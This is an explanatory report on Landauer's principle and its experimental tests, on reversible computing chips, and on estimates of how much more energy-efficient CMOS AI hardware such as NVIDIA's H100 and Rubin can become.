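# Landauer's principle and how much further computing hardware can improve in cost and energy efficiency

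## What is the least energy a computation can use?

According to Landauer's principle, any device that erases a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the principle in 1961. The minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit at room temperature. It depends only on temperature, not on the device's materials or design, so people who forecast the progress of computing hardware use it as an outer limit.

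Engineers will probably reach other limits before the physical bound. A chip technology can stop improving well before it reaches that bound, and the price of computation depends on factories and financing as well as energy. This report covers the physical bound first because it is fixed, so the other limits can be judged against it.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Energy efficiency is measured here in operations per joule (FLOP/J), which is the same as operations per second per watt. CMOS is the transistor technology used in nearly all present processors. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts chips of that time at about 10^13 FLOP/J. Each operation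 therefore used about 35 million times the energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasing one bit.

### Why erasure releases heat

A memory that holds one bit needs two distinct states that it doesn't switch between on its own. One example is a particle in a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge, where the left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. The memory's entropy is roughly a measure of how many states are open to it. If the particle is equally likely to be in either valley, statistical mechanics gives an entropy of k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit to 0, using the same procedure whichever valley the particle started in, leaves only one state open and reduces the memory's entropy to zero.

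The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k_B ln 2 that the memory lost. At temperature T, that gain takes the form of heat:

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2

At 300 kelvin the right-hand side comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule therefore pays for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

The energy minimum applies because the same procedure must work for both starting states. Someone who already knew that the bit was a 1 could move the particle across with a procedure made for that case, in principle without using any energy.

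Ordinary logic also discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) classifies AND, NAND, OR and XOR, along with erasure, as logically irreversible, meaning that the output does not determine the input. An AND gate that receives random inputs and then discards them loses about 1.2 bits per operation on average.

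Cooling the hardware lowers the bound, which is proportional to temperature, but does not lower the total energy needed once refrigeration is included. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the bound is about seventy times smaller than at room temperature. But a refrigerator then has to pump the heat up to room temperature, and the work that even a perfect refrigerator needs brings the total back to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

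### Laboratory tests

For half a century nobody could check the principle because the heat is so small. Experimenters solved this by calculating the heat from a particle's motion. If they know the shape of the energy landscape and film the particle's path through it, they can work out how much work was done on the particle.

A team around Antoine Bérut and Sergio Ciliberto in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and Bérut and colleagues later set out the details. They suspended a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water and switched a laser beam between two spots about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second. This created two positions where the bead tended to stay, representing 0 and 1, with an energy barrier between them. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier from more than 8 k_B T to about 2.2 k_B T, dragged the bead towards the 0 side by moving the water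 cell, and raised the barrier again. They varied the length of the drag from a few seconds to 40 and repeated each version a few hundred times. Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, the average heat released was 0.72 k_B T, against a predicted 0.693 k_B T.

That is close, but the test had weaknesses. The error bars on the individual points were 0.15 k_B T. The bead also ended in the wrong valley in a few percent of runs, and the team averaged only the successful ones. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, described the earlier work as partial erasure and built an apparatus to improve on it. A camera located a 200-nanometre fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and electrodes pushed it as a two-valley landscape would. This let them set a ridge of 13 k_B T between the valleys, high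 enough to keep the particle where they had put it. Their extrapolated figure was 0.71 ± 0.03 k_B T.

They also ran a control, which is the most persuasive part of the experiment. They lowered and raised the ridge as before but left out the tilt towards one side, so the particle finished in either valley at random and the number of possible states stayed at two. The extrapolated work was 0.05 ± 0.03 k_B T, close to zero.

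Other groups have tested the bound on systems closer to real devices. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports that erasing bits stored in tiny magnetic islands released heat consistent with the bound, within two standard deviations. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, came close to the bound with a micro-mechanical system. The newest test uses as its memory a cantilever, which is like a microscopic springboard, with a tip that moves by about a nanometre due to thermal motion. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, report that erasing this memory slowly reaches the bound to within an uncertainty of 1%.

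*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that drove a single magnetic vortex back and forth between two resting places in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. The work per cycle was as low as four times the Landauer bound at that temperature. The result is not another confirmation of the bound, because a steady back-and-forth drive does not erase anything. The paper's statement that erasure would use energy within a factor of ten of the bound is based on numerical analysis.

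### The price of speed and reliability

All these experiments approach the bound by going slowly. For a particle in a thick fluid, theory gives the least average work for an erasure lasting a time τ as

W = k_B T (ln 2 + B/τ)

where B is roughly the time the particle needs to diffuse from one valley to the other. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, derived upper and lower limits on this extra cost. In the Lyon experiment B was about 8 seconds, so if the formula held that far, an erasure in one second would have cost nearly 9 k_B T. Smaller and nimbler devices have a much smaller B, so nobody should read the bead's figures across to a transistor. The pattern does carry over: for a given device, haste costs energy.

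Barros and colleagues studied very fast erasure. Their cantilever swings about a thousand times a second and takes roughly two swings to settle. If the erasure is quicker than that, the heat has no time to escape, the memory warms up, and the least work for a device with very little friction rises from 0.69 to 1 k_B T. Their simple procedure needed much more work than this as the erasure got faster, and it soon left the bit in the wrong state more than 10% of the time. For an erasure lasting one swing, a procedure they found by machine learning needed a quarter of the simple procedure's work. It failed in 0.1% to 1% of such fast erasures, a good result for a cantilever but far too unreliable for a processor.

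Reliability enters in a less obvious way. If an erasure succeeds only with probability p, some of the original uncertainty survives and the minimum is lower:

Q ≥ k_B T [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The theoretical minimum is 0.19 k_B T at 80% success and 0.64 k_B T at 99%, so demanding near-perfect erasure can raise it only as far as k_B T ln 2. In practice, the ridge takes more energy. Thermal motion can carry a particle over a low ridge, and simulations that Bérut and colleagues cite gave about 94% success with a ridge of 8 k_B T and 99% with one of 15 k_B T. A chip that must perform many billions of operations without an error needs a still higher ridge. An ideal device would recover the energy it uses to raise the ridge, but ordinary circuits lose that energy at every switch. Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies of 2014 at about 1,000 k_B T.

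### Norton's objection

Most physicists accept the principle, but John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for about two decades that the standard proofs of it are flawed.

Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, argues that it is a mistake to treat uncertainty about a state as thermodynamic entropy. This objection applies to the derivation above, which gave the memory an entropy of k_B ln 2 because the bit might be either 0 or 1. He also objects that the proofs rely on idealised steps that create no entropy. For example, a 2007 proof by the philosopher James Ladyman and colleagues assumes that a gas of one molecule can expand reversibly. Norton replies that everything jitters at that scale, and that a process must create entropy to overcome the jitter and finish reliably. He holds that this entropy far exceeds the minimum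 set by Landauer's principle, which would make that minimum irrelevant.

Norton accepts that strong erasure, which leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the bit was, requires a minimum energy above zero. He finds no such minimum for weak erasure, which lets the surroundings keep a trace of the bit. For example, suppose a molecule is trapped in the left or right half of a box. Turning the box by ninety degrees makes the molecule's left-right position independent of where it began, but its height still depends on it. He concedes that he knows of no procedure for the more useful kind of weak erasure, in which the trace is only a slight difference in how the surroundings warm up.

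The fullest reply comes from Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, who derives the principle from statistical mechanics without ignoring fluctuations and without assuming that reversible processes exist. If one procedure takes n distinguishable states to a single state, and δ_i is the entropy created when it starts from state i, then

Σ exp(−δ_i / k_B) ≤ 1

It follows that the average δ_i is at least k_B ln n, which for one bit is Landauer's figure. Any single δ_i can be tiny, but they cannot all be tiny at once. Myrvold adds that fluctuations do not prevent a process from coming arbitrarily close to reversibility, because the quantities that matter are averages over many runs. Norton and John Earman had earlier objected that the principle follows from the second law and so cannot be used to defend that law. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's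 Demon*, thought this objection had the most merit, but it does not affect the size of the bound.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. Myrvold treats the fields and pistons that drive the process as external, and Jun and colleagues likewise left out the energy used by their camera, computer and lamp. Norton counts the system and its whole environment. The experiments therefore confirm the energy spent on the particle but leave open his objection about the energy used by everything that moves it. In a chip, one clock drives many circuits, so the clock's energy per bit might be small, but that is an engineering question.

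The dispute matters less for the ceiling on efficiency than its length might suggest. If Norton is right about fluctuations, real machines need more energy than Landauer's minimum, so the ceiling is lower. Only weak erasure could raise it.

### From erasures to operations per joule

To convert the bound into a limit on FLOP/J, we must assume how many bits each floating-point operation erases. If each operation erases n bits at 300 kelvin, the limit is 3.5 × 10^20 / n FLOP/J.

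Forethought takes n, the number of bits erased per operation, to be about 10 for 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps. Its rough estimate of the limit is therefore about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of 2025 chips.

Real circuits erase much more than that, because each gate overwrites its previous output every time it runs. The schoolbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers uses 64 AND gates and 56 small adders, or about 320 gates. At one erasure per gate, the maximum efficiency falls to around 10^18 FLOP/J. Higher precision lowers it further, because the number of gates grows with the square of the number of bits.

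| What counts as an erasure | Erasures per operation | Ceiling at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Bits lost between input and output, 8-bit (Forethought) | about 10 | 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J |
| One per gate, 8-bit multiplication | about 320 | 1 × 10^18 FLOP/J |
| One per gate, 24-bit multiplication (the core of a 32-bit FLOP) | about 3,300 | 1 × 10^17 FLOP/J |

The gate counts are for simple textbook designs and leave out the handling of exponents, so they are accurate only to within a factor of a few. Even so, the ceilings for the same 8-bit multiplication under the same physical law differ by a factor of thirty, so any figure for "the Landauer limit" in FLOP/J depends on the choice of n. All three rows assume erasure at the minimum energy and leave out the extra energy needed for speed.

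Forethought's smaller count is not a strict minimum either. When a program multiplies by a stored number that it will need again, that number stays in memory. If the other input does too, the multiplication erases no information, and Landauer's principle requires no heat until something overwrites the inputs.

### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, turned this observation into a general method in 1973. His reversible computer keeps a record of every step, so that each state determines the one before it. When the answer is ready, the machine copies it onto blank memory, which erases nothing. It then runs the computation backwards, which returns the record to its blank state and leaves only the input and the answer. Any computation can run this way, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum on the energy used by the steps between input and answer.

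The method needs extra memory and time, because the record grows with every step and the backward run roughly doubles the number of steps. Bennett later showed that a machine can store much less at once if it clears the record in stages, though it must then repeat some steps. The answers also take up blank memory, and eventually erasing them releases the Landauer heat, but only for those final bits.

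Logical reversibility saves no energy unless the circuit is built to recover it. A CMOS gate holds a 1 as charge on a wire. An ordinary gate connects that wire abruptly to the power supply or to ground, and the stored energy becomes heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the supply voltage gradually, so that most of the charge flows back to the supply for use in the next step. Reversible logic preserves another signal that depends on whether the wire holds a 1. The circuit needs this signal to match the supply's voltage to the wire's before connecting them. Without it, the wire discharges abruptly, as in an ordinary gate.

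The gradual ramp also makes these circuits slow. Doubling the ramp time halves the losses in the wires. Hannah Earley, chief technology officer of the London startup Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. The figure makes sense for power, because each operation uses half as much energy and the chip does half as many per second. Earley added that two slow chips can then match one fast chip using half the electricity, though the customer has to buy two chips. Transistors also leak current whether or not they switch, so at some point slowing down further stops saving energy.

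### What reversible chips had shown by 2026

Michael Frank built test systems with reversible logic at MIT in the 1990s, later worked at Sandia National Laboratories, and is now a senior scientist at Vaire. The company's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, on one piece of silicon. Frank says in the Science News article *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that no earlier physical chip had done this.

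In a test in August 2025, Ice River drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip was made in a 22-nanometre CMOS process and ran at a data frequency of 500 MHz, with "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, where anything above 1.0 is a net gain. If the factor is the energy of a conventional circuit divided by that of the new one, the adder saved 29%, which agrees with the Science News figure, and the capacitor array saved 44%. The array computes nothing, so the adder's figure is the better guide to how much energy the chip saves on logic. Kahn's (2025) *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* had earlier relayed the company's statement that initial tests showed a 50% saving.

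Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised, with shift registers and adders. A 30% saving also leaves energy use far above the Landauer bound. When a switch uses around 1,000 k_B T, the unavoidable heat from erasing one bit is less than 0.1% of that energy, and Ice River recovers some of the rest. The chip is a test of energy recovery and does not yet show that a working processor can go below the Landauer bound.

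Vaire aims for 1 GHz in production chips, and for a second chip that competes with conventional designs on performance, power and area. Its entry for an industry conference, AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing*, describes a route to production silicon "this decade", and Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Outside engineers are more positive about the idea than about the timetable. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because it is slow and compensating with more chips costs money. In April 2026, the industry analyst Jon Peddie still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept in *Vaire Computing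 bets on reversible chips*.

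## How much more energy-efficient can conventional chips become?

Conventional CMOS chips use energy each time a transistor switches and each time they charge the wires that carry signals. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up both uses and estimated that CMOS chips could become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI processor of the time.

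Their model splits the energy of one operation, E, between transistors and wires:

E = (Q_S × N_T) + (C_L × L × N × V²)

The efficiency in FLOP/J is then 1/E. The estimate is meant to be an optimistic limit, so it is for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers (FP4), which needs the smallest circuits and which some AI systems can tolerate. Each input has a range, and the midpoints below are geometric, meaning the square root of the product of the two ends.

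| Input | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_S | Heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| N_T | Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C_L | Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | 6.3 × 10^-11 F/m |
| L | Average length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| N | Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
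| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

### Transistors

Reliable switching takes perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy. Earlier estimates of the minimum heat per switch ranged from about 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 joules, and Ho and colleagues raised the upper end to 10^-18 joules.

To estimate the number of switches, they began with a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It has 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, or 368 transistors. They rounded this down to 300, because a circuit designed as a whole can share some parts, and assumed that only a tenth of the transistors switch during any one operation, which gives the lower figure of 30. For the upper figure of 3,000, they assumed that all 300 transistors switch and added a tenfold overhead for the circuitry that controls the arithmetic.

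A tenfold overhead seems realistic, based on the H100. It has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for every FP16 (16-bit) operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that leaves about 49,000 per operation, ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

### Wires

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire stores per volt. Charging a wire and draining it again uses energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage.

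Ho and colleagues found that wire capacitance stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 roadmap expected no fall over the next 15 years. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the best insulators are often too brittle to manufacture with. Spacing the wires further apart makes signals travel further. A tenfold improvement, the lower end of the range, is therefore a generous estimate.

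Wires can get shorter if transistors shrink. From the H100's power draw, Ho and colleagues inferred about 240 nanometres of wire per switching transistor, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between transistor gates. To estimate the range of wire lengths, they kept that ratio and varied the spacing from 38 nanometres, the roadmap's projection for 2037, down to 2.5 nanometres, which would require a gate about as wide as one repeating unit of the silicon crystal. They also assumed that each switch charges at least one wire, so N has the same range as N_T.

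Voltage affects energy use the most because the formula squares it. Chips in 2023 ran at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues doubted that complex logic could work with so small a difference. They used a range from 0.1 volts to the roadmap's projection of 0.6 volts.

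### Costs left out as too small

A chip the size of the H100, built from older transistors that each leak about 10 nanoamperes, would lose 520 watts to leakage, most of its power budget. FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that spread in the 2010s, leak far less. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite for them, the same chip would lose about 0.01 watts, and they expect leakage to fall by a further factor of several hundred or more. A chip at the midpoint efficiency would use about 0.01 watts to do 10^14 operations per second, and the leakage after that further fall would be less than 1% of this.

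The argument weakens at very low voltage. Zhai and colleagues (2005), whom Ho and colleagues cite, found that a multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because below that voltage, more energy was lost to leakage than was saved by lowering the voltage further.

The model also omits the brief current that flows directly from supply to ground as a gate switches. Including it would change the answer by at most a factor of 1.5. Ho and colleagues also left out the energy of storing data because they considered it small compared with the other energy uses.

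### From the inputs to a 200-fold gain

At the midpoints, switching uses 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300, or about 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation. The wires use 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.06, or about 5.5 × 10^-17 joules. The total is 1.07 × 10^-16 joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule.

The published figure is about half that, 4.7 × 10^15. Ho and colleagues obtained it from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they repeatedly drew a random value for each input from its range. They treated each factor of ten within a range as equally likely and took the geometric mean of the results.

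The mean falls below the midpoint figure because E is a sum. If the wire term is ten times its midpoint value, the total rises more than fivefold, but if it is a tenth of that value, the total falls by less than half because the transistor term remains. Unfavorable draws therefore lower the mean more than favorable draws raise it. Drawing all the inputs independently gives a mean of about 5 × 10^15. Ho and colleagues also let the inputs vary together, in case they are linked in unknown ways. This widens the spread and lowers the mean a little more.

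The H100 does not offer FP4, so the limit must be converted to FP16 before the two can be compared. The conversion assumes that energy per operation scales with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the limit at 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule. The H100 does about 10^15 FP16 operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so the limit is about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

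The simulation's standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. That puts the headroom between about 40 and 1,000 times, and Ho and colleagues give the range as 50 to 1,000 on Epoch's website. If the spread follows a bell curve, this range covers only about two-thirds of the probability. A 95% range would run from about 8 to 5,000.

### Errors in the published arithmetic

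The paper has several slips, and none of them changes the result much.

Its summary table gives the limit from wires alone as 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, but the stated inputs give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. Both printed figures match the formula's results if the voltage is not squared. The same mistake in the simulation would have lowered the headline figure to roughly 2.5 × 10^15, so the simulation evidently squared the voltage and only the table is wrong.

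The paper also gives the Landauer bound at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is k_B T without the factor ln 2. Its formula for the minimum voltage is missing a logarithm, so as printed it gives 0.104 volts instead of 0.036. Neither error affects the result, because Ho and colleagues took their range for Q_S from earlier estimates of real switches and chose 0.1 volts as the lower end of the voltage range by judgement.

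The estimate of wire length is less reliable. It assumes that the H100 runs at 1 volt. At 0.7 volts, the same calculation gives about 490 nanometres per transistor, which would double the wire term. But the calculation also attributes the chip's entire 700 watts to the wires, which overstates their length, so the two errors partly cancel.

### Memory, voltage and precision

A bigger doubt is that the model counts only wires about as long as those inside the arithmetic unit, which leaves out the energy used to fetch numbers from the memory chips beside the processor. Ho and colleagues did this deliberately to get an upper limit on efficiency. According to their own survey, reading one bit from memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, so reading a 16-bit number uses as much energy as 110 operations on an H100. On a chip at the FP16 limit, with memory no better than today's, it would use as much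 energy as 24,000 operations.

NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for Rubin, its newest processor, lists 35 × 10^15 FP4 operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, or about 200 operations for each bit fetched. If fetching a bit takes 5 × 10^-12 joules, a program that used both in full could not exceed 4 × 10^13 FP4/J, about twice Rubin's present efficiency, even if the arithmetic took no energy. Newer memory may well need less energy per bit, and programs can reuse each number more often. Still, a gain of several hundredfold would require memory energy per operation to fall by a similar factor, and the model does not examine whether it can.

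The voltage range is optimistic as well. Datta and colleagues (2022), another of the paper's sources, argue that practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts: 0.2 to limit leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Fixing the voltage at 0.5 volts, with everything else at its midpoint, lowers the efficiency from 9.3 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15 FP4/J.

The estimate of headroom also depends on how limits are converted between number formats. If energy scaled with the square of precision, halving the number of bits would let a chip do four times as many operations per joule, but for years the usual gain was closer to two. The H100 roughly doubles its speed from FP16 to FP8, as does Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA's 2025 processor. Applying a twofold gain per halving to Epoch's FP4 limit would put the FP16 limit at 1.2 × 10^15 and the H100's headroom at about 830 instead of 207.

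The gain is smaller partly because, besides multiplying, a chip adds up the products, often at higher precision, and moves data around. NVIDIA's 4-bit format adds further work because, as NVIDIA explains, every block of 16 numbers carries an 8-bit scale factor and a further 32-bit factor applies to the whole array. Designers also choose how much of the chip to give to each format. Rubin gains more than fourfold from FP16 to FP8 and then twofold from FP8 to FP4, which probably reflects those choices more than any law of circuits.

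### The headroom of newer chips

Chips that run FP4 are now common, and comparing them with the FP4 limit avoids the conversion. The table compares each chip's efficiency (peak speed divided by rated power) with Epoch's limits of 2.9 × 10^14 FP16/J and 4.7 × 10^15 FP4/J.

| Chip | Power | FP16/J | FP16 headroom | FP4/J | FP4 headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207 | – | – |
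| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 × 10^12 | 160 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 440 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 (2026) | 750 W | – | – | 1.3 × 10^13 | 350 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 1,800 W | 2.2 × 10^12 | 130 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 240 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 2,000 W (assumed) | 2.5 × 10^12 | 120 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 230 |
| Meta MTIA 500 (due 2027) | 1,700 W | 2.9 × 10^12 | 100 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 270 |

The NVIDIA and AMD speeds are "dense", meaning they exclude the speedup from skipping zeros, which can inflate the advertised number. The Maia figure comes from Microsoft's *Maia 200*, which gives the speed as "over" 10^16 FP4 operations per second. The Meta figures come from a specification table in Tom's Hardware.

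Two of the power ratings are uncertain. NVIDIA's datasheet uses 1,800 watts for Rubin in its performance comparisons, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports a final rating of 2,300 watts. The higher rating would raise Rubin's headroom to about 170 in FP16 and 310 in FP4, and make it no more efficient than Blackwell Ultra in FP16. AMD has not disclosed the MI455X's power draw. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) reports that it is probably somewhat more than 2,000 watts, so the chip's headroom is probably a little larger than the table shows.

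The remaining room for improvement differs by a factor of about two to three depending on the number format. Rubin's energy efficiency could still improve 130-fold in FP16 and 240-fold in FP4, because Rubin gains a factor of 8.75 from FP16 to FP4, whereas Epoch's conversion assumes 16. The FP4 figure is the better guide because it needs no conversion and designers are focusing on FP4. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, notes that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's previous generation in FP4 but only about 1.6 times as fast in FP16.

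Switching to shorter number formats gives a larger gain than either column shows. The FP4 limit is about 3,300 times more energy-efficient than FP16 on an H100, and Rubin running FP4 is already 14 times more efficient. Part of that gain comes from calculating less precisely, which is useful only where the task allows it.

These are peak speeds for a single chip. NVIDIA warns that rated power is a planning figure and does not predict what a real workload draws. A whole data centre needs more power per chip. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin processors, which comes to 2,500 watts per processor and about 1.4 × 10^13 FP4/J at peak. Epoch's limit does not cover how far cooling and networking can improve.

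### Cannell's lower estimate

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the energy efficiency of brains and computers, argued in online discussions from 2022 onwards that much less room remains. Drawing on engineering studies, he estimated that a practical switch, including its local wiring, needs at least about 2 × 10^-18 joules. He compared this with NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card, which draws 450 watts and has 76 billion transistors running at 2.2 billion cycles per second. If half of them switch in each cycle, each switch takes about 5 × 10^-18 joules, only two or three times his minimum. He expected transistor density to improve by another one or two orders of magnitude, but switching energy to improve less.

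One critic replied that the RTX 4090 is a poor test because its maker raises voltage and clock speed to win gaming benchmarks. The same calculation for the iPhone 14's chip gave about 4.5 × 10^-19 joules per switch, well below Cannell's supposed minimum. Cannell answered that far fewer than half the transistors may be active at once, so the energy per switch would be higher. If a tenth are active, the iPhone chip uses 2.2 × 10^-18 joules per switch, just above the minimum. But the RTX 4090 then uses 2.7 × 10^-17 joules, which undercuts his first calculation because it leaves room for a more than tenfold improvement.

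Epoch's and Cannell's estimates are closer than they sound. At its midpoint values, Epoch's model implies about 3.6 × 10^-19 joules per switch, including its wire, which is a fifth or sixth of Cannell's 2 × 10^-18. Using Cannell's figure in the model with 300 switches per operation gives 1.7 × 10^15 FP4/J. That is within Epoch's range and about 85 times Rubin's efficiency, consistent with the one or two orders of magnitude of improvement that one reader inferred from Cannell's work.

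The estimates differ in where the gains would come from. At 5 × 10^-18 joules per switch, Rubin's energy use corresponds to about 10,000 switches per FP4 operation. On Cannell's account of the physics, better transistors can improve efficiency by a factor of only 2.5, and the remaining factor of 34 has to come from designs that switch fewer transistors per operation. Specialised chips do this, but they can run fewer kinds of program. Cannell also stressed that moving data uses more energy than arithmetic, which is the same weakness seen in Epoch's model from the memory figures.

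His critic agreed that another millionfold gain from irreversible computers is out of reach and that progress would slow soon. Another participant offered Cannell a $1,000 bet that price-performance would keep doubling at least every three years. They never made the bet, and it would not have settled how much more energy-efficient chips can become, since a chip can become cheaper without using less energy.

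### Designs outside the estimate

Ho and colleagues defined CMOS narrowly enough to make the calculation possible. Their limit covers digital chips that represent data as electric charge, discard information as they compute, and keep memory separate from logic. It allows for new transistor shapes such as FinFETs. It excludes:

- analog computing, which works with continuous quantities in place of bits
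- optical links and devices that store data in electron spin
- in-memory computing, which does arithmetic where the data sits
- reversible and adiabatic circuits
- engineered nanomaterials, such as wires made of carbon nanotubes

Some of these could reduce the energy use that limits CMOS. Optical links would replace some of the wires whose energy use the model counts. In-memory computing would cut memory traffic, which the model leaves out, so it could make a real chip more efficient even if the arithmetic never got past Epoch's limit.

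## How long can gains per watt and per dollar continue?

If energy efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate, AI chips will reach Epoch's central estimate of the CMOS limit, 207 times the efficiency of the H100, around 2039. Price-performance could improve for a few years longer, until the cost of electricity keeps the price of computation from falling further. Both dates are extrapolated from past trends, so their reliability depends on what drove those trends.

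### The trend in energy efficiency

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that computations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, a hundredfold gain per decade. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”, is in IEEE Spectrum this month*, put the doubling time since 2000 at 2.7 years, a gain of about 13-fold per decade. Transistors were still shrinking, but from the mid-2000s designers could no longer lower the voltage in step with their size.

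Leading AI chips have improved faster than that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that their energy efficiency doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which lists work up to September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year.

The rate at which energy efficiency improves depends heavily on the number format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured whole machines built between 2019 and March 2025 and found that efficiency grew 34% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, with a 90% interval of 25 to 43%. Rating each machine by its highest speed in any format raised the figure to 51%. The format makes an even larger difference when comparing the H100 of 2022 with the Rubin of 2026. In FP16, Rubin does about 1.6 times as many operations per joule, a gain of 12% a year. In the shortest format each chip offers, FP8 for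 the H100 and FP4 for Rubin, the gain is about 60% a year.

### Where the gains came from

NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference keynote, breaks down a thousandfold rise in the speed of single chips over ten years. Later NVIDIA slides, published by the National Academies, extend the analysis to the B200, a Blackwell chip.

| Source of speed | Up to the H100 | Up to the B200 |
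|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors and other process gains | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chips | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | about 5,000× |

Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the same 12 years in which speed rose 5,000-fold. Dividing out the gains from shorter numbers and skipped zeros leaves a factor of about 20, or 28% a year, which is close to Koomey's rate since 2000. This calculation is rough because NVIDIA's factors are for speed, and the energy savings may divide differently.

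Shorter number formats have contributed the most to past gains and have the least room for further improvement. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026), multipliers have become so small that addition now uses more energy than multiplication. In 7-nanometre chips, a 32-bit floating-point addition takes 3.8 × 10^-13 joules, compared with 2.1 × 10^-13 for a 16-bit multiplication. Shortening the inputs further saves less, because the sums usually stay in a longer format.

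Shorter numbers still reduce memory traffic, which uses far more energy than either operation. Halving the length of a stored number halves the energy needed to fetch it.

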